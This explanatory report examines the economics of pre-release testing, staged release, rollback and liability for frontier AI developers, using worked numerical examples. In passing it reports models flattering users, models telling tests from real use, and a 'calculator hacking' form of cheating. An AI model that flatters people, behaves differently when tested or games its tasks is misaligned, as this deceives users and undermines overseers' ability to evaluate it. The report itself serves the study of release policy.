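# Pre-release testing and post-release recall: the incentives of frontier AI developers

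## Testing before release and correction afterwards: the terms and a worked example

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains and releases general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available. Before each launch, it must decide how long to test. Another month of testing may reveal a fault before it can do much damage, but it costs money and delays the product. The company can instead launch sooner and deal with faults as they appear. Makers of cars, drugs and ordinary software face much the same choice, and most of the research on it comes from those industries. The choice is more complicated for AI developers because they can undo only some releases.

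### What a developer can test before launch

Pre-release testing means everything a developer does to find dangerous abilities or faults before general release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes in some detail how the company tested updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Staff ran each candidate version on large sets of questions in mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced employees then spent long periods talking to it to catch problems the scores might miss. Safety evaluations checked how it responded to malicious users and to questions about suicide or health. For the most capable models, the company also looked for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teams (people who attack a model on purpose) tried to break their safeguards. The last step was an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the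 new version and the company looked at their ratings and usage.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the same kinds of test, on a larger scale, for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. The tests of dangerous abilities put Astra at the "Critical" level for hacking, the first OpenAI model to reach it. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. To test the safeguards, OpenAI had staff, outsiders and automated attackers try to get round them. To study behaviour, it ran the model through more than 54,000 simulated tasks from its own coding work and counted the seriously misaligned actions, meaning roughly those that went against what the model's operators intended. Astra was flagged for about half as many of these actions as its predecessor.

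Once the results are in, a developer can launch the model, stage its release, or hold it back. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a limited group first and widens access as evidence comes in. OpenAI planned to do this with Astra's most advanced hacking functions, giving them to a group of testers before a wider set of defenders. CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI had decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Two months later, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety work could keep up.

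No amount of testing finds every problem. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, argued that the range of possible uses is too wide to cover, that some harms arise only when a model interacts with other systems or is exploited by inventive criminals, and that users may find ways to make a model more capable months after its launch. A newer problem is that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before deployment.

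*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares forecasts with what the company's models went on to do in ChatGPT. Where the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, the company's usual set of difficult prompts gave the right direction of change 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A newer method, which replays real past conversations with the new model supplying the next answer, was right 92 percent of the time on the same comparison. Its worst forecast, however, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for a kind of cheating called "calculator hacking", and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour tracked for the model in that forecast, the new method was on average no better than assuming that nothing would change. These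 figures describe forecasts of how often known faults occur, not the share of serious faults that testing catches, which would be far more useful here but is much harder to measure.

### What a developer can do afterwards

Post-release correction is any step after launch that reduces harm. O'Brien and colleagues list these steps roughly from least to most severe: blocking particular users, limiting how many requests anyone may send, filtering outputs or removing a feature, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. A developer can combine them, for instance by keeping a hospital connected while cutting off everyone else.

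The GPT-4o episode shows how quickly the milder steps can work. OpenAI finished rolling out an update on Friday, April 25, 2025, and by Sunday it was clear that the new version flattered users and encouraged bad impulses. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday they began a rollback (replacing a released version with an earlier one), which took about 24 hours.

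Suspending access is harder on customers. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that access through Anthropic's own platforms returned on July 1. The suspension was reversible, but customers went without the models for nearly three weeks.

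In this context, a "recall" is an attempt to take a product already supplied out of use, whether the maker or a regulator starts it. *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024), based on a review of several hundred documents and interviews with 25 practitioners, concludes that recall laws apply to physical goods and not to services, which would exclude chatbots. It also concludes that a software update counts as a recall if it fixes a safety defect in a product, even if the product stays with its owner. European law is broader. Under *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, recalling an AI system includes "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it, which seems to cover switching off a model on a company's servers. The same article defines withdrawal as stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, though in everyday use the term covers any complete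 removal of a model by its developer.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Nearly all of these steps depend on the developer still controlling the model. The developer keeps that control with a hosted model, which runs on servers belonging to the developer or a partner. Users reach it through a website or their own programs and never hold the model itself. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists what the developer can therefore do: watch for misuse, update a filter for everyone at once, cut off a customer or shut the model down. GPT-4o, Astra and Fable 5 are hosted models.

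An open-weight model lets anyone download, copy and alter its weights, the numbers that make it work. Researchers can inspect the model, hospitals can run it without sending records to an outside company, and small firms can adapt it cheaply. But the developer cannot recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o rollback with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have reversed in the same way. Users can also switch off any filter that comes with the weights and retrain the model to undo its safety training. A developer can publish a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that this helps only if the people running the old one adopt it. Websites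 that host the files can take them down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but determined ones will find another copy.

### What a failure costs the developer

When a released model turns out to have a serious fault, the developer may face four kinds of cost.

- It pays for the repair. Engineers have to find the cause, change the model and test it again, often while an older version does the work. Makers of physical goods also pay for replacements and refunds.
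- It loses sales and trust. O'Brien and colleagues note that a shutdown can break the products that customers have built on a model and send those customers to a competitor. The more businesses depend on the model, the more a shutdown costs, so a developer may hesitate to order one.
- It may owe damages to the people it has harmed. Astvansh and colleagues describe this duty for makers and sellers of consumer goods, who cannot escape it by contract. How far it extends to AI models is less clear.
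- It may face a fine or a ban. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, for example, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

The reputational penalty is the part of a firm's total loss that exceeds repair costs, damages and fines because customers or partners trust the firm less.

Much of the harm may fall on people other than the developer. If a fraudster uses a model to empty the bank account of someone who has no dealings with the developer, the victim bears the loss unless a court makes the developer pay. Economists call such harm an externality. A court can collect only what a firm owns, so harm beyond that amount does not deter the firm. Conversely, when customers leave for a rival with an equally good product, the developer loses money but society as a whole loses very little. A firm's losses and the public's therefore overlap only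 partly, and in principle either can be larger.

### Under-testing in figures

A developer under-tests when it stops testing even though another round would reduce expected harm to society by more than the round costs. Even a careful developer that calculates correctly can under-test if testing is worth sufficiently less to the firm than to society as a whole.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer has a model ready and is considering one more month of tests. The delay would cost 20 million dollars, and for simplicity the private and social costs are the same. There is a 10 percent chance that the model has a serious fault. The tests would catch such a fault 60 percent of the time, and the firm would then fix it before launch at no further cost. A fault still present at release would do 1 billion dollars of harm.

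The tests prevent that harm only if there is a fault and they catch it, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.60, or 6 percent. The expected harm prevented is therefore 6 percent of 1,000 million, or 60 million. The month of tests would cost the public 20 million, so it is worth having.

Now suppose that the firm expects to bear 15 percent of the harm, through all four kinds of cost together. To the firm the same tests are worth 15 percent of 60 million, which is 9 million. It would be spending 20 million to save 9 million, and it launches. The decision leaves the firm 11 million better off on average and the public 40 million worse off. In general the firm runs the tests only if

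share of harm it bears × chance of a fault × chance of catching it × harm ≥ cost of delay.

With these numbers the share has to be at least 20/60, or one third.

| Share of the harm the firm bears | Value of the tests to the firm (million dollars) | Cost of the delay (million dollars) | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9 | 20 | Launches now |
| One third | 20 | 20 | Just willing to test |
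| 50% | 30 | 20 | Tests |
| 100% | 60 | 20 | Tests |

The answer also depends on the other figures. If the tests caught only 20 percent of serious faults, they would be worth 20 million to the public, which would barely cover their cost. If they caught any fewer, skipping them would be the right decision for society as well. The quality of testing therefore matters as much as its length. The example also leaves out the possibility of stopping harm early after launch, which can make an early release more attractive for a hosted model.

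A firm can also test too much. Suppose the delay costs the firm 20 million, as before, but also costs users 50 million in benefits they would have had from the model, such as hours of work saved. The month of testing now costs society 70 million and prevents 60 million in harm. A firm that had to pay for all of the harm would still test, because it would compare the 60 million with only its own 20 million, and society would be 10 million worse off. Making developers pay for more of the harm therefore moves them towards the right amount of testing only up to a point, which depends on how much users lose by waiting.

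### What each kind of evidence can settle

Nobody has real values for all the terms in this calculation, and different kinds of research help estimate different terms. Economic models can show which way an incentive pushes under stated assumptions, such as whether being able to repair a product later leads a firm to test less, but not how large the effect is at any actual company. Studies of stock prices after recalls come closer to estimating the share of harm that a firm bears, because they measure how much its owners lose and whether that exceeds the direct costs of the recall. These studies are possible only for publicly traded companies, and most of them cover cars, drugs and other physical goods.

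Natural experiments are the best way to find out whether firms change their behaviour when their liability changes. In these, a court ruling or new law changes the liability of some firms but not of similar ones, so researchers can compare the two groups. The good examples come from medicine, where regulators also review many products before sale, and these examples are only weak evidence about AI developers.

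Evidence from AI itself is more directly relevant but weaker in design. Case histories of hosted models can show how quickly a developer noticed a fault and what it did, but there are few of them, and no one knows what another month of testing would have found. Records of how long developers test can show whether testing time is shrinking, though a short test with good methods may catch more than a long one with poor methods. Download counts and altered copies of open-weight models give some idea of how much harm later corrections cannot reach. Statutes, lawsuits and insurance contracts show what a developer would formally owe, which may be much more than it expects to pay in practice.

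## Economic models of release timing when defects can be fixed later

The example of one more month of testing left out the option of launching with some faults and repairing them later, which software makers do all the time. Economists have modelled that choice since the early 2000s, first for programs that customers install on their own computers and more recently for software on the vendor's servers and for AI. They disagree about whether firms release too early, mostly because they make different assumptions about the cost of undoing a mistake and how mistakes are discovered.

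### Patches for installed software

In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang model a vendor that decides when to release a program and how much to spend on patches, the updates that repair copies already sold. An earlier release brings in customers sooner but leaves more bugs in the program. The most important feature of the model is that writing a patch is a one-time cost, while sending it to one more customer costs practically nothing.

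Suppose a software patch costs $3 million to write. That is $300 per customer with 10,000 customers and $3 with a million. A carmaker replacing a $100 part pays $100 per car however many cars it has sold. The software vendor therefore has a reason, which the carmaker lacks, to launch early and patch later, when its market has grown. Arora, Caulkins and Telang conclude that market size has no effect on the quality of physical goods. They also find that, at comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods would, and then spends more on support.

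In the model, the software monopolist releases later than would be best for society, and with fewer bugs. This can happen because a monopolist does not collect all the benefit of an early release. Suppose it could launch a month sooner by spending an extra $15 million on patches. A million customers would each get a month of use worth $20 to them, after allowing for the bugs, but the firm could charge each of them only $10 more. It would be spending $15 million to collect $10 million, so it waits and removes more bugs first. Society loses because the earlier launch would have been worth $20 million, more than the extra cost of the patches. A monopolist's high price also keeps some people from buying, which leaves fewer users to share the fixed cost of a patch.

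The result counts against the assumption that firms always under-test, but it applies only to a vendor and its customers. Customers pay less for a program that crashes, so the vendor loses money on such bugs, but they may not pay less for a program with a flaw that lets criminals attack strangers. The economic model is therefore a better guide to how an AI developer will test for wrong answers and outages than to how it will test for use in fraud or cyberattacks.

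The case for patching later would also be weaker if late repairs took much more work than early ones, as many engineers believe. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tested this belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no evidence for it. But they measured the effort of resolving an issue, not the damage it may do to users before it is fixed.

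Competition leads to earlier releases. The working paper behind the 2006 article, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), adds a second firm to the model. The firm whose product offers customers more value then always releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first but more patching afterwards. Early release and patching reinforce each other, because a firm that is good at patching can release sooner. Since the monopolist releases later than is best for society, some of this speeding up is beneficial, but competition doesn't guarantee the socially optimal release date.

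*I Don't "Recall"* (Kim, Koenigsberg and Ofek, 2022) models two competing firms that can each run a slow test that rules out any defect, or skip it and risk a recall that costs money and damages their reputation. Both may skip the test to avoid losing early sales to the other, even though both would earn more if they had committed to testing. A costlier recall can make firms more inclined to skip the test, because it may bankrupt a rival and leave the survivor with less competition. If AI developers are in a similar position, they might all gain from a rule that made everyone test, and heavier penalties for failure would not necessarily have the same effect.

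### Software on the vendor's own servers

Choudhary and Zhang (2015), in *Patching the Cloud*, find that a vendor that runs its software for customers does best by releasing it earlier and with more defects than a vendor whose customers run the program themselves, even though the hosted vendor bears more of the cost when something goes wrong. The hosted vendor also patches a smaller proportion of the defects and earns a larger profit despite its higher defect costs.

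This is consistent with the earlier inequality, in which a firm that bears more of the harm is readier to test, because the two cases differ in who bears the rest of the harm. In the earlier example it fell on the public, and the firm ignored most of it. With installed software it falls on customers, who pay less for a program they expect to cause trouble. The vendor therefore already bears at least part of the harm through a lower price, and a hosted vendor that bears the harm directly need not be more cautious.

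Choudhary and Zhang also find that the hosted vendor may leave fewer defects after patching than is efficient, even though it leaves more than the vendor of installed software does. Leaving some defects is efficient because repairs take engineers' time and some defects hardly matter. A hosted product can therefore start out with more defects and still receive more repair work than is justified.

Hosted AI resembles this case in several ways. The developer pays for the servers, deals with outages and can repair the product for everyone at once, as with the GPT-4o rollback. Developers are therefore likely to release hosted models earlier and with more faults than installed programs, even if they bear many of the consequences. This may not be too early if the faults mostly inconvenience paying customers. But the finding about excessive repair is not reassuring when the faults harm outsiders,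 because their losses do not affect the vendor's operating costs or what its customers will pay.

### When a release cannot be undone

All of this depends on the vendor being able to reach the product after launch. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how irreversibility changes a decision. In the classic case of land use, a society that leaves a valley alone can still build a reservoir there later, but it cannot get the valley back once it is flooded. If better information may arrive in the meantime, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

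An invented example shows how much the ability to withdraw a product can matter. A new product has an 80 percent chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 20 percent chance of causing a loss of 30. The developer can release it permanently now. Or it can wait until it knows whether the product is harmful, which reduces its payoff by 1, and then release the product only if it is safe. If the developer can withdraw the product, it can also release now and withdraw a harmful product after a tenth of the loss has occurred.

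| Choice | Product is safe (80%) | Product is harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release permanently now | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Wait, then decide | 9 | −1 | 7 |
| Release now, withdraw if harmful | 10 | −3 | 7.4 |

A permanent release has a positive expected value, but waiting is worth 5 more. Releasing now is better than waiting only if the developer withdraws the product before one sixth of the loss (5 out of 30) has occurred.

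The value of waiting also depends on how much the developer learns from it. If tests during the delay caught a harmful product only 60 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, waiting would be worth 4.6. That is more than a permanent release is worth, but much less than a release the developer can withdraw.

The firm's best choice can differ from society's. Suppose the firm receives the whole gain and pays for the delay, but bears only 15 percent of any loss. A permanent release is then worth 8 − 0.9, or 7.1, to the firm, while waiting is worth 7. The firm releases at once, and society gets an expected value of 2 instead of 7.

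A hosted model fits the last row of the table only for some kinds of harm. Flattery that encourages bad decisions does its damage over days or weeks, so a rollback can prevent most of it. But if a model gives someone working instructions for a weapon, switching it off afterwards does not take the instructions back. The speed of the harm matters as much as the developer's control of the servers, which the developer lacks when the weights are open.

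### Learning by waiting and learning from use

The developer in the example learned by waiting, and *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) builds a much fuller model on the same assumption. In the model, each of an economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, sectors that have adopted the new technology suffer damage in proportion to how capable it is, and some of them cannot switch back.

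Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year is mildly good news. With an initial probability of 20 percent, and an average wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming at all, the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and about 3 percent after 40. A sector should switch when

gain from switching now > chance of disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if stuck.

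The loss from being stuck with the new technology includes both the continuing damage and the output the old technology would have produced. As a disaster becomes less likely, the right-hand side falls and more sectors should switch, starting with the least dangerous.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming that half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth slows adoption in this model partly because the potential damage also grows faster. In addition, when growth is high compared with the rate at which people discount the future, most of the benefits lie far ahead, so a short delay gives up little of their total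 value. If the damage is smaller than what the sector produces with the new technology, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

Private firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model use the same rule but count only the damage they would bear themselves, so they adopt too fast. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-written disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. If so, social media would adopt early even though it should wait longest. A tax on use, set for each sector at the expected damage that its firms ignore, would correct both problems. A single tax rate across all sectors would delay adoption but could not change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and bars the others from adopting until a set date.

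The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. The starting probability, for instance, is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and Acemoglu and Lensman say there is huge uncertainty about the values that matter. A developer that hosts its own model might also expect withdrawal to be easier than the economic model assumes. If every sector could switch back at once, the right-hand side of the rule would be zero and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. But controlling the servers does not guarantee that sectors can switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, where it may be impossible to reverse their use even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. The developer could switch off its model, but pupils and teachers would already have changed how they work.

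*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) disputes the assumption that good or bad news about a technology arrives however few people use it. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where harm is discovered only through real use. In the paper's two-period model of learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so it is zero if nobody adopts.

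A technology might bring benefits of 10 in each of two periods but have a 35 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 30 in each. The second period counts for nine tenths as much as the first. Adopting the technology everywhere in the first period is worth 10 − 0.35 × 30, or −0.5, so a planner who could learn nothing would never adopt it. But full adoption also reveals whether the technology is harmful. If society can then drop a harmful technology, the second period offers a 65 percent chance of another 10 with no risk of damage. This adds 0.9 × 0.65 × 10, or 5.85, which makes early adoption worth 5.35 in all. With the other figures unchanged, early adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below about 49 percent.

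If society cannot drop the technology, full adoption is worth −0.95, because the expected loss continues into the second period. Partial adoption can still be worthwhile. A larger trial makes a discovery more likely, but the discovery helps only the part of the economy that has not yet adopted the technology. In this example, the best share is about 46 percent, which is worth roughly 0.9.

The next table gives Gans's general results. Each entry compares first-period adoption with the level the planner would choose if learning were impossible. An optimist here is a planner who expects the benefits to exceed the damage on average, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

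| How harm comes to light | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Through real use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; can be faster for a pessimist |
| In the lab, with time | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

So delay is the right response mainly when adoption is permanent and an optimistic planner would otherwise have gone ahead. Both papers support delay in that case, but they differ mainly on whether anyone can learn enough without releasing the product.

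Evidence from software gives Gans some support. *We'll Fix It in Post* (2021), a study of video game update notes, explains that players behave in more ways than testers or automated tools can reproduce, so many bugs appear only after customers start to play. In August and Niculescu's (2013) model, early release has a related advantage because error reports from users make bugs cheaper to find and fix. They quote Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, who said in 2002 that such reports had helped the company eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP with a single update. The flattery in GPT-4o also became obvious only after the full launch.

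How well private testing works for AI probably depends on the fault. A developer can test in private whether a model can break into a computer network, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Measuring in private how a model affects lonely users over several months is much harder. Gans similarly argues that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave in much the same way in use as in testing, but less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product, as they may with social media or AI in schools.

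Developers use staged release to learn from use before everyone adopts the model. The 46 percent in the example is far larger than a typical first stage because Gans assumes that a trial with 5 percent of users would have only a 5 percent chance of revealing the harm. A closely watched group of 5 percent may well reveal much more, since a common fault can appear among only a few thousand users. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), who treat irreversible release as a special case, assume that beta tests can provide information without general adoption. Small trials are less likely to reveal rare misuse, because the few people who would try it may not be among the first users.

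### When withdrawal is possible but expensive

Many products can be withdrawn after release, but only at a high cost. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) studies such cases from a regulator's point of view. The regulator can block an activity in advance, or allow it, observe its effects and then order the firm to undo it. The analysis is meant for company mergers, but also for drugs, oil drilling and genetically modified crops.

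Once an activity is under way, the regulator should undo it only if the harm still to come is greater than the cost of undoing it. If a product will do 50 million dollars of further harm and withdrawing it costs 60 million, it should stay, even though allowing it was a mistake. Before an activity starts, the regulator should allow it if it is good for society on average. If it is bad on average, the regulator should block it when undoing it would cost more than a certain threshold. Below that threshold, it may be better to allow even an activity that looks bad, because the trial costs little and may show that the activity is good. The threshold is higher when the future after the trial is longer or the effects are more uncertain, because the information from the trial is then worth more.

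A regulator's power to reverse its decision later also changes how firms behave. A firm may drop a socially beneficial project because it fears a costly reversal, and the regulator can then do better by promising not to review the project again. A firm may also behave better to avoid a reversal. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that this could explain why Facebook limited message forwarding on WhatsApp to reduce misinformation.

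A firm can also deliberately make itself harder to stop, which is more worrying for AI. In the model, a firm has a reason to raise the cost of reversal because a high cost discourages the regulator from ordering it. American and European regulators approved Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014. One of the European Commission's reasons was that combining the two services would be technically difficult. Facebook later began to integrate them anyway, which made a break-up more expensive by the time the US Federal Trade Commission sued the company in 2020.

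An AI developer could do something similar by encouraging hospitals, banks and government offices to build their systems around one model that is hard to replace. It might do so only to win customers, but either way a regulator could not switch off the model without interrupting services that people need. A hosted model that is easy to withdraw in its first week can therefore become very disruptive to withdraw two years later.

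### Records of patches and car repairs

Data on software patches allow a partial test of these models. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) examined how long vendors took to repair security flaws that they shared with other vendors. Competition from sellers of similar products brought a patch forward by 52 days on average. The risk that another affected vendor would publish its patch first, and so reveal the flaw to attackers, brought patches forward by about 24 days. A product with 10 percent higher sales got its patch about 2.5 days sooner, which fits the idea that a fixed repair cost is easier to justify in a larger market.

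The published version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), uses the same source of variation, the number of vendors that share a flaw, and also finds that competition speeds up repair. This is good evidence about service after launch, but it does not show that competition improves the product at launch, and the models of competition give reasons to expect the opposite. A fast patch also does little for customers whose data was stolen before it arrived.

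Cars ought to provide the better test. Until fairly recently, carmakers had to bring a car into a garage to change its software, but many can now do this over the air, through the car's own internet connection. Consumer Reports lists Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Porsche and Stellantis among the companies that have issued recalls owners could complete this way. If *Sell First, Fix Later* applies to carmakers, these companies should have started to launch cars earlier and with more software faults than companies that still rely on garages. A researcher could compare the faults in new models before and after each company made the change, but no published study appears to have done so.

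The existing figures do not show whether easier repairs have made carmakers careless. Slashdot's *Tesla's Lead in Car Software Updates Remains Unchallenged* (2025) reports that more than 13 million vehicles were recalled over software problems in 2024, up 35 percent from the year before. The increase may reflect carelessness, but cars also contain more software every year, and companies may be more willing to announce recalls that do not require a garage visit. *Quantifying the Impact of Software Updates through First Time Quality* (2026) has somewhat more relevant data from a vehicle plant, where production quality fell after major software releases and usually recovered within one to three weeks. But these data measure problems on the production line, not the faults that reach customers.

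Over-the-air repair is cheaper for carmakers than a garage visit, but it still costs more than a software patch, which a vendor can copy for nothing. ABI Research's *By 2028, Automakers Will Save US$1.5 Billion Using Over-the-Air Updates* (2023) puts the cost of carrying out software recalls in person at half a billion dollars a year. Slashdot also relays an estimate from the supplier Harman Automotive that an update costs 66.50 dollars per vehicle for each gigabyte of data. At that price, sending one gigabyte to a million cars would cost 66.5 million dollars.

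A company also does not always repair a defect as soon as it could. *Before It's Too Late*, a study of recall timing that combines a model with data from the car industry, finds that a profit-maximising manufacturer may deliberately delay a recall when it notices the defect early in the product's life, with most sales still to come.

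## Economic models of how liability affects testing and recall

Making companies pay for more of the harm they cause can lead to more testing, but economists have found several ways in which it can also lead to less testing or later recalls. In the example of one more month of tests, a developer that bore 15 percent of the harm launched at once, while one that bore half of it ran the tests. The developer in that example decided only whether to run the tests before launch. A real company also decides whether to keep looking for faults after launch, whether to act on what it finds, and whether to sell the product at all, and liability affects each of these decisions.

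### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that negligence gives a stronger incentive to take care, because a company that takes enough care escapes liability altogether. Under strict liability, taking care only makes the company less likely to have to pay.

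In the earlier example, a month of tests costs 20 million dollars and reduces expected harm from 100 million to 40 million. Under strict liability, a company that can pay all damages cuts its expected damages by 60 million if it tests. Under negligence, if courts regard the tests as the care required, testing removes the full 100 million, because the company owes nothing for harm from faults that careful tests miss.

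Under a negligence rule, however, the careful company ignores the remaining 40 million of expected harm. If the model brings in 30 million after the cost of testing and benefits nobody else, the company launches it and society is 10 million worse off. A court must also decide which tests a reasonable developer would have run, while strict liability requires only proof of the harm and its cause.

However, strict liability can discourage some safeguards. Under one American legal test, a product malfunctions when it does not work as its maker evidently intended, and the maker is strictly liable. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, argues that this test works badly for AI because the stated aim of a safeguard, such as "filter harmful content", is usually perfect safety. If a filter stops 95 of every 100 harmful answers, the other five count as malfunctions.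 Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. A developer with no filter has stated no such aim, so it might avoid strict liability on this ground.

### Harm larger than the firm can pay for

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion faces a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm can lose no more than $10 billion, so it acts as if the expected loss were only $100 million. Even if the law makes it liable for all the harm and every victim wins in court, the firm bears only a tenth of the expected harm, and doubling the damages would not increase its expected loss.

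Now suppose that tests costing 80 million dollars would halve the risk. They are worth 500 million to the public but only 50 million to a strictly liable firm, which skips them. Under negligence, the same tests would free the firm from an expected loss of 100 million, so it would run them. Shavell concludes that limited assets reduce care less under negligence than under strict liability, though a firm with few enough assets will be careless under either rule. In Shavell's model, care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* assumes instead that care costs money, as testing does, and finds that strict liability then leads to more care than negligence. Theory therefore doesn't settle which rule would suit AI developers better.

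Limited assets also affect whether a firm takes on a risky activity at all. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, simply because the utility cannot lose more than its $100 million.

Insurance could cover harm that exceeds a firm's assets, but a firm with few assets has little reason to buy it. If someone with $30,000 could cause $100,000 in harm, 70% of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses they would never have borne. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers making insurance compulsory or requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Either rule can shut out small firms whose products are worth having, and compulsory insurance makes firms more careful only if insurers can see how careful they are. An insurer could easily check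 how many weeks an AI developer spent on testing, but would find it much harder to judge how good the tests were.

Limited liability weakens a company's incentive to prevent harm whether or not it can recall its product, but the problem is worse when it can't. Harm from an open-weight model can keep growing after the fault is discovered, and once the damages exceed what the developer owns, it has no financial reason to prevent more. If the harm grows slowly enough, the developer of a hosted model can switch the model off before damages reach that point.

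### Buying back a dangerous product

*Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Spier, 2011) examines a company that discovers how dangerous its product is only after selling it. The company can pay a fixed cost to contact its customers and offer to buy the product back. Under strict liability, customers expect compensation for any injury, so they ignore the danger and return the product only if the offer exceeds what continued use is worth to them.

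Suppose a million customers own the product, and each will suffer 100 dollars of harm on average by keeping it. The value they place on keeping it is spread evenly between 20 and 220 dollars. The 400,000 customers who value it at less than 100 dollars should stop using it. They would all return it for 100 dollars, but the company would save nothing, because each return would cost it as much as the damages it avoided. The company saves the most by offering 60 dollars. Only 200,000 customers accept, and the company saves 40 dollars on each, or 8 million dollars in all.

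The company also makes such offers too rarely. The customers who return the product for 60 dollars valued it at 40 on average, so together they gain 4 million dollars, which the company ignores. If contacting everyone costs 10 million, the company makes no offer, because the buyback is worth only 8 million to it, even though it is worth 12 million to society. In Spier's model, the company makes an offer only when the danger exceeds a threshold, and that threshold is too high.

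A duty to warn can correct both problems. Under this rule, the company is liable only if it fails to warn customers of a danger great enough to justify the cost of the warning. After a warning, customers bear the harm themselves, so all 400,000 who value the product at less than 100 dollars stop using it. Spier notes that more than 30 American states have adopted some version of this duty since 1998. By contrast, American common law imposes no duty to recall a product unless the government orders it, as Bexis (2024) explains on a blog about drug and device law. The duty to warn is hard for courts to apply because they need to know how dangerous the product is, what a warning costs and how much customers value the product.

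The choice of rule also changes how much a safer design is worth. Suppose contacting customers costs only 2 million dollars, so the strictly liable company does make its offer. The losses in the next table include the remaining harm, the value customers give up and the cost of contacting them.

| Rule | Customers who stop using the product | Total loss if the fault appears (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
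| No liability | None | 100 |
| Strict liability, with a buyback | 200,000 | 90 |
| Duty to warn | 400,000 | 86 |

Preventing the fault at the design stage is most valuable when the company has no liability, because nothing will limit the harm later. Buyers who know this will pay more for a safer product, which gives the company a strong incentive to make one. The option of a buyback weakens that incentive, and a duty to warn weakens it further. But the duty to warn gives the best overall result, because spending 95 million dollars to prevent a loss of 86 million would be wasteful.

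This ranking assumes that buyers can see how safe the product is. If they cannot, Spier suggests that strict liability may encourage safer design than a duty to warn, because a company with only a duty to warn can avoid damages just by issuing the warning. AI is closer to this second case, since buyers can hardly judge how well a developer has tested a model. They also have little reason to pay for tests that protect strangers.

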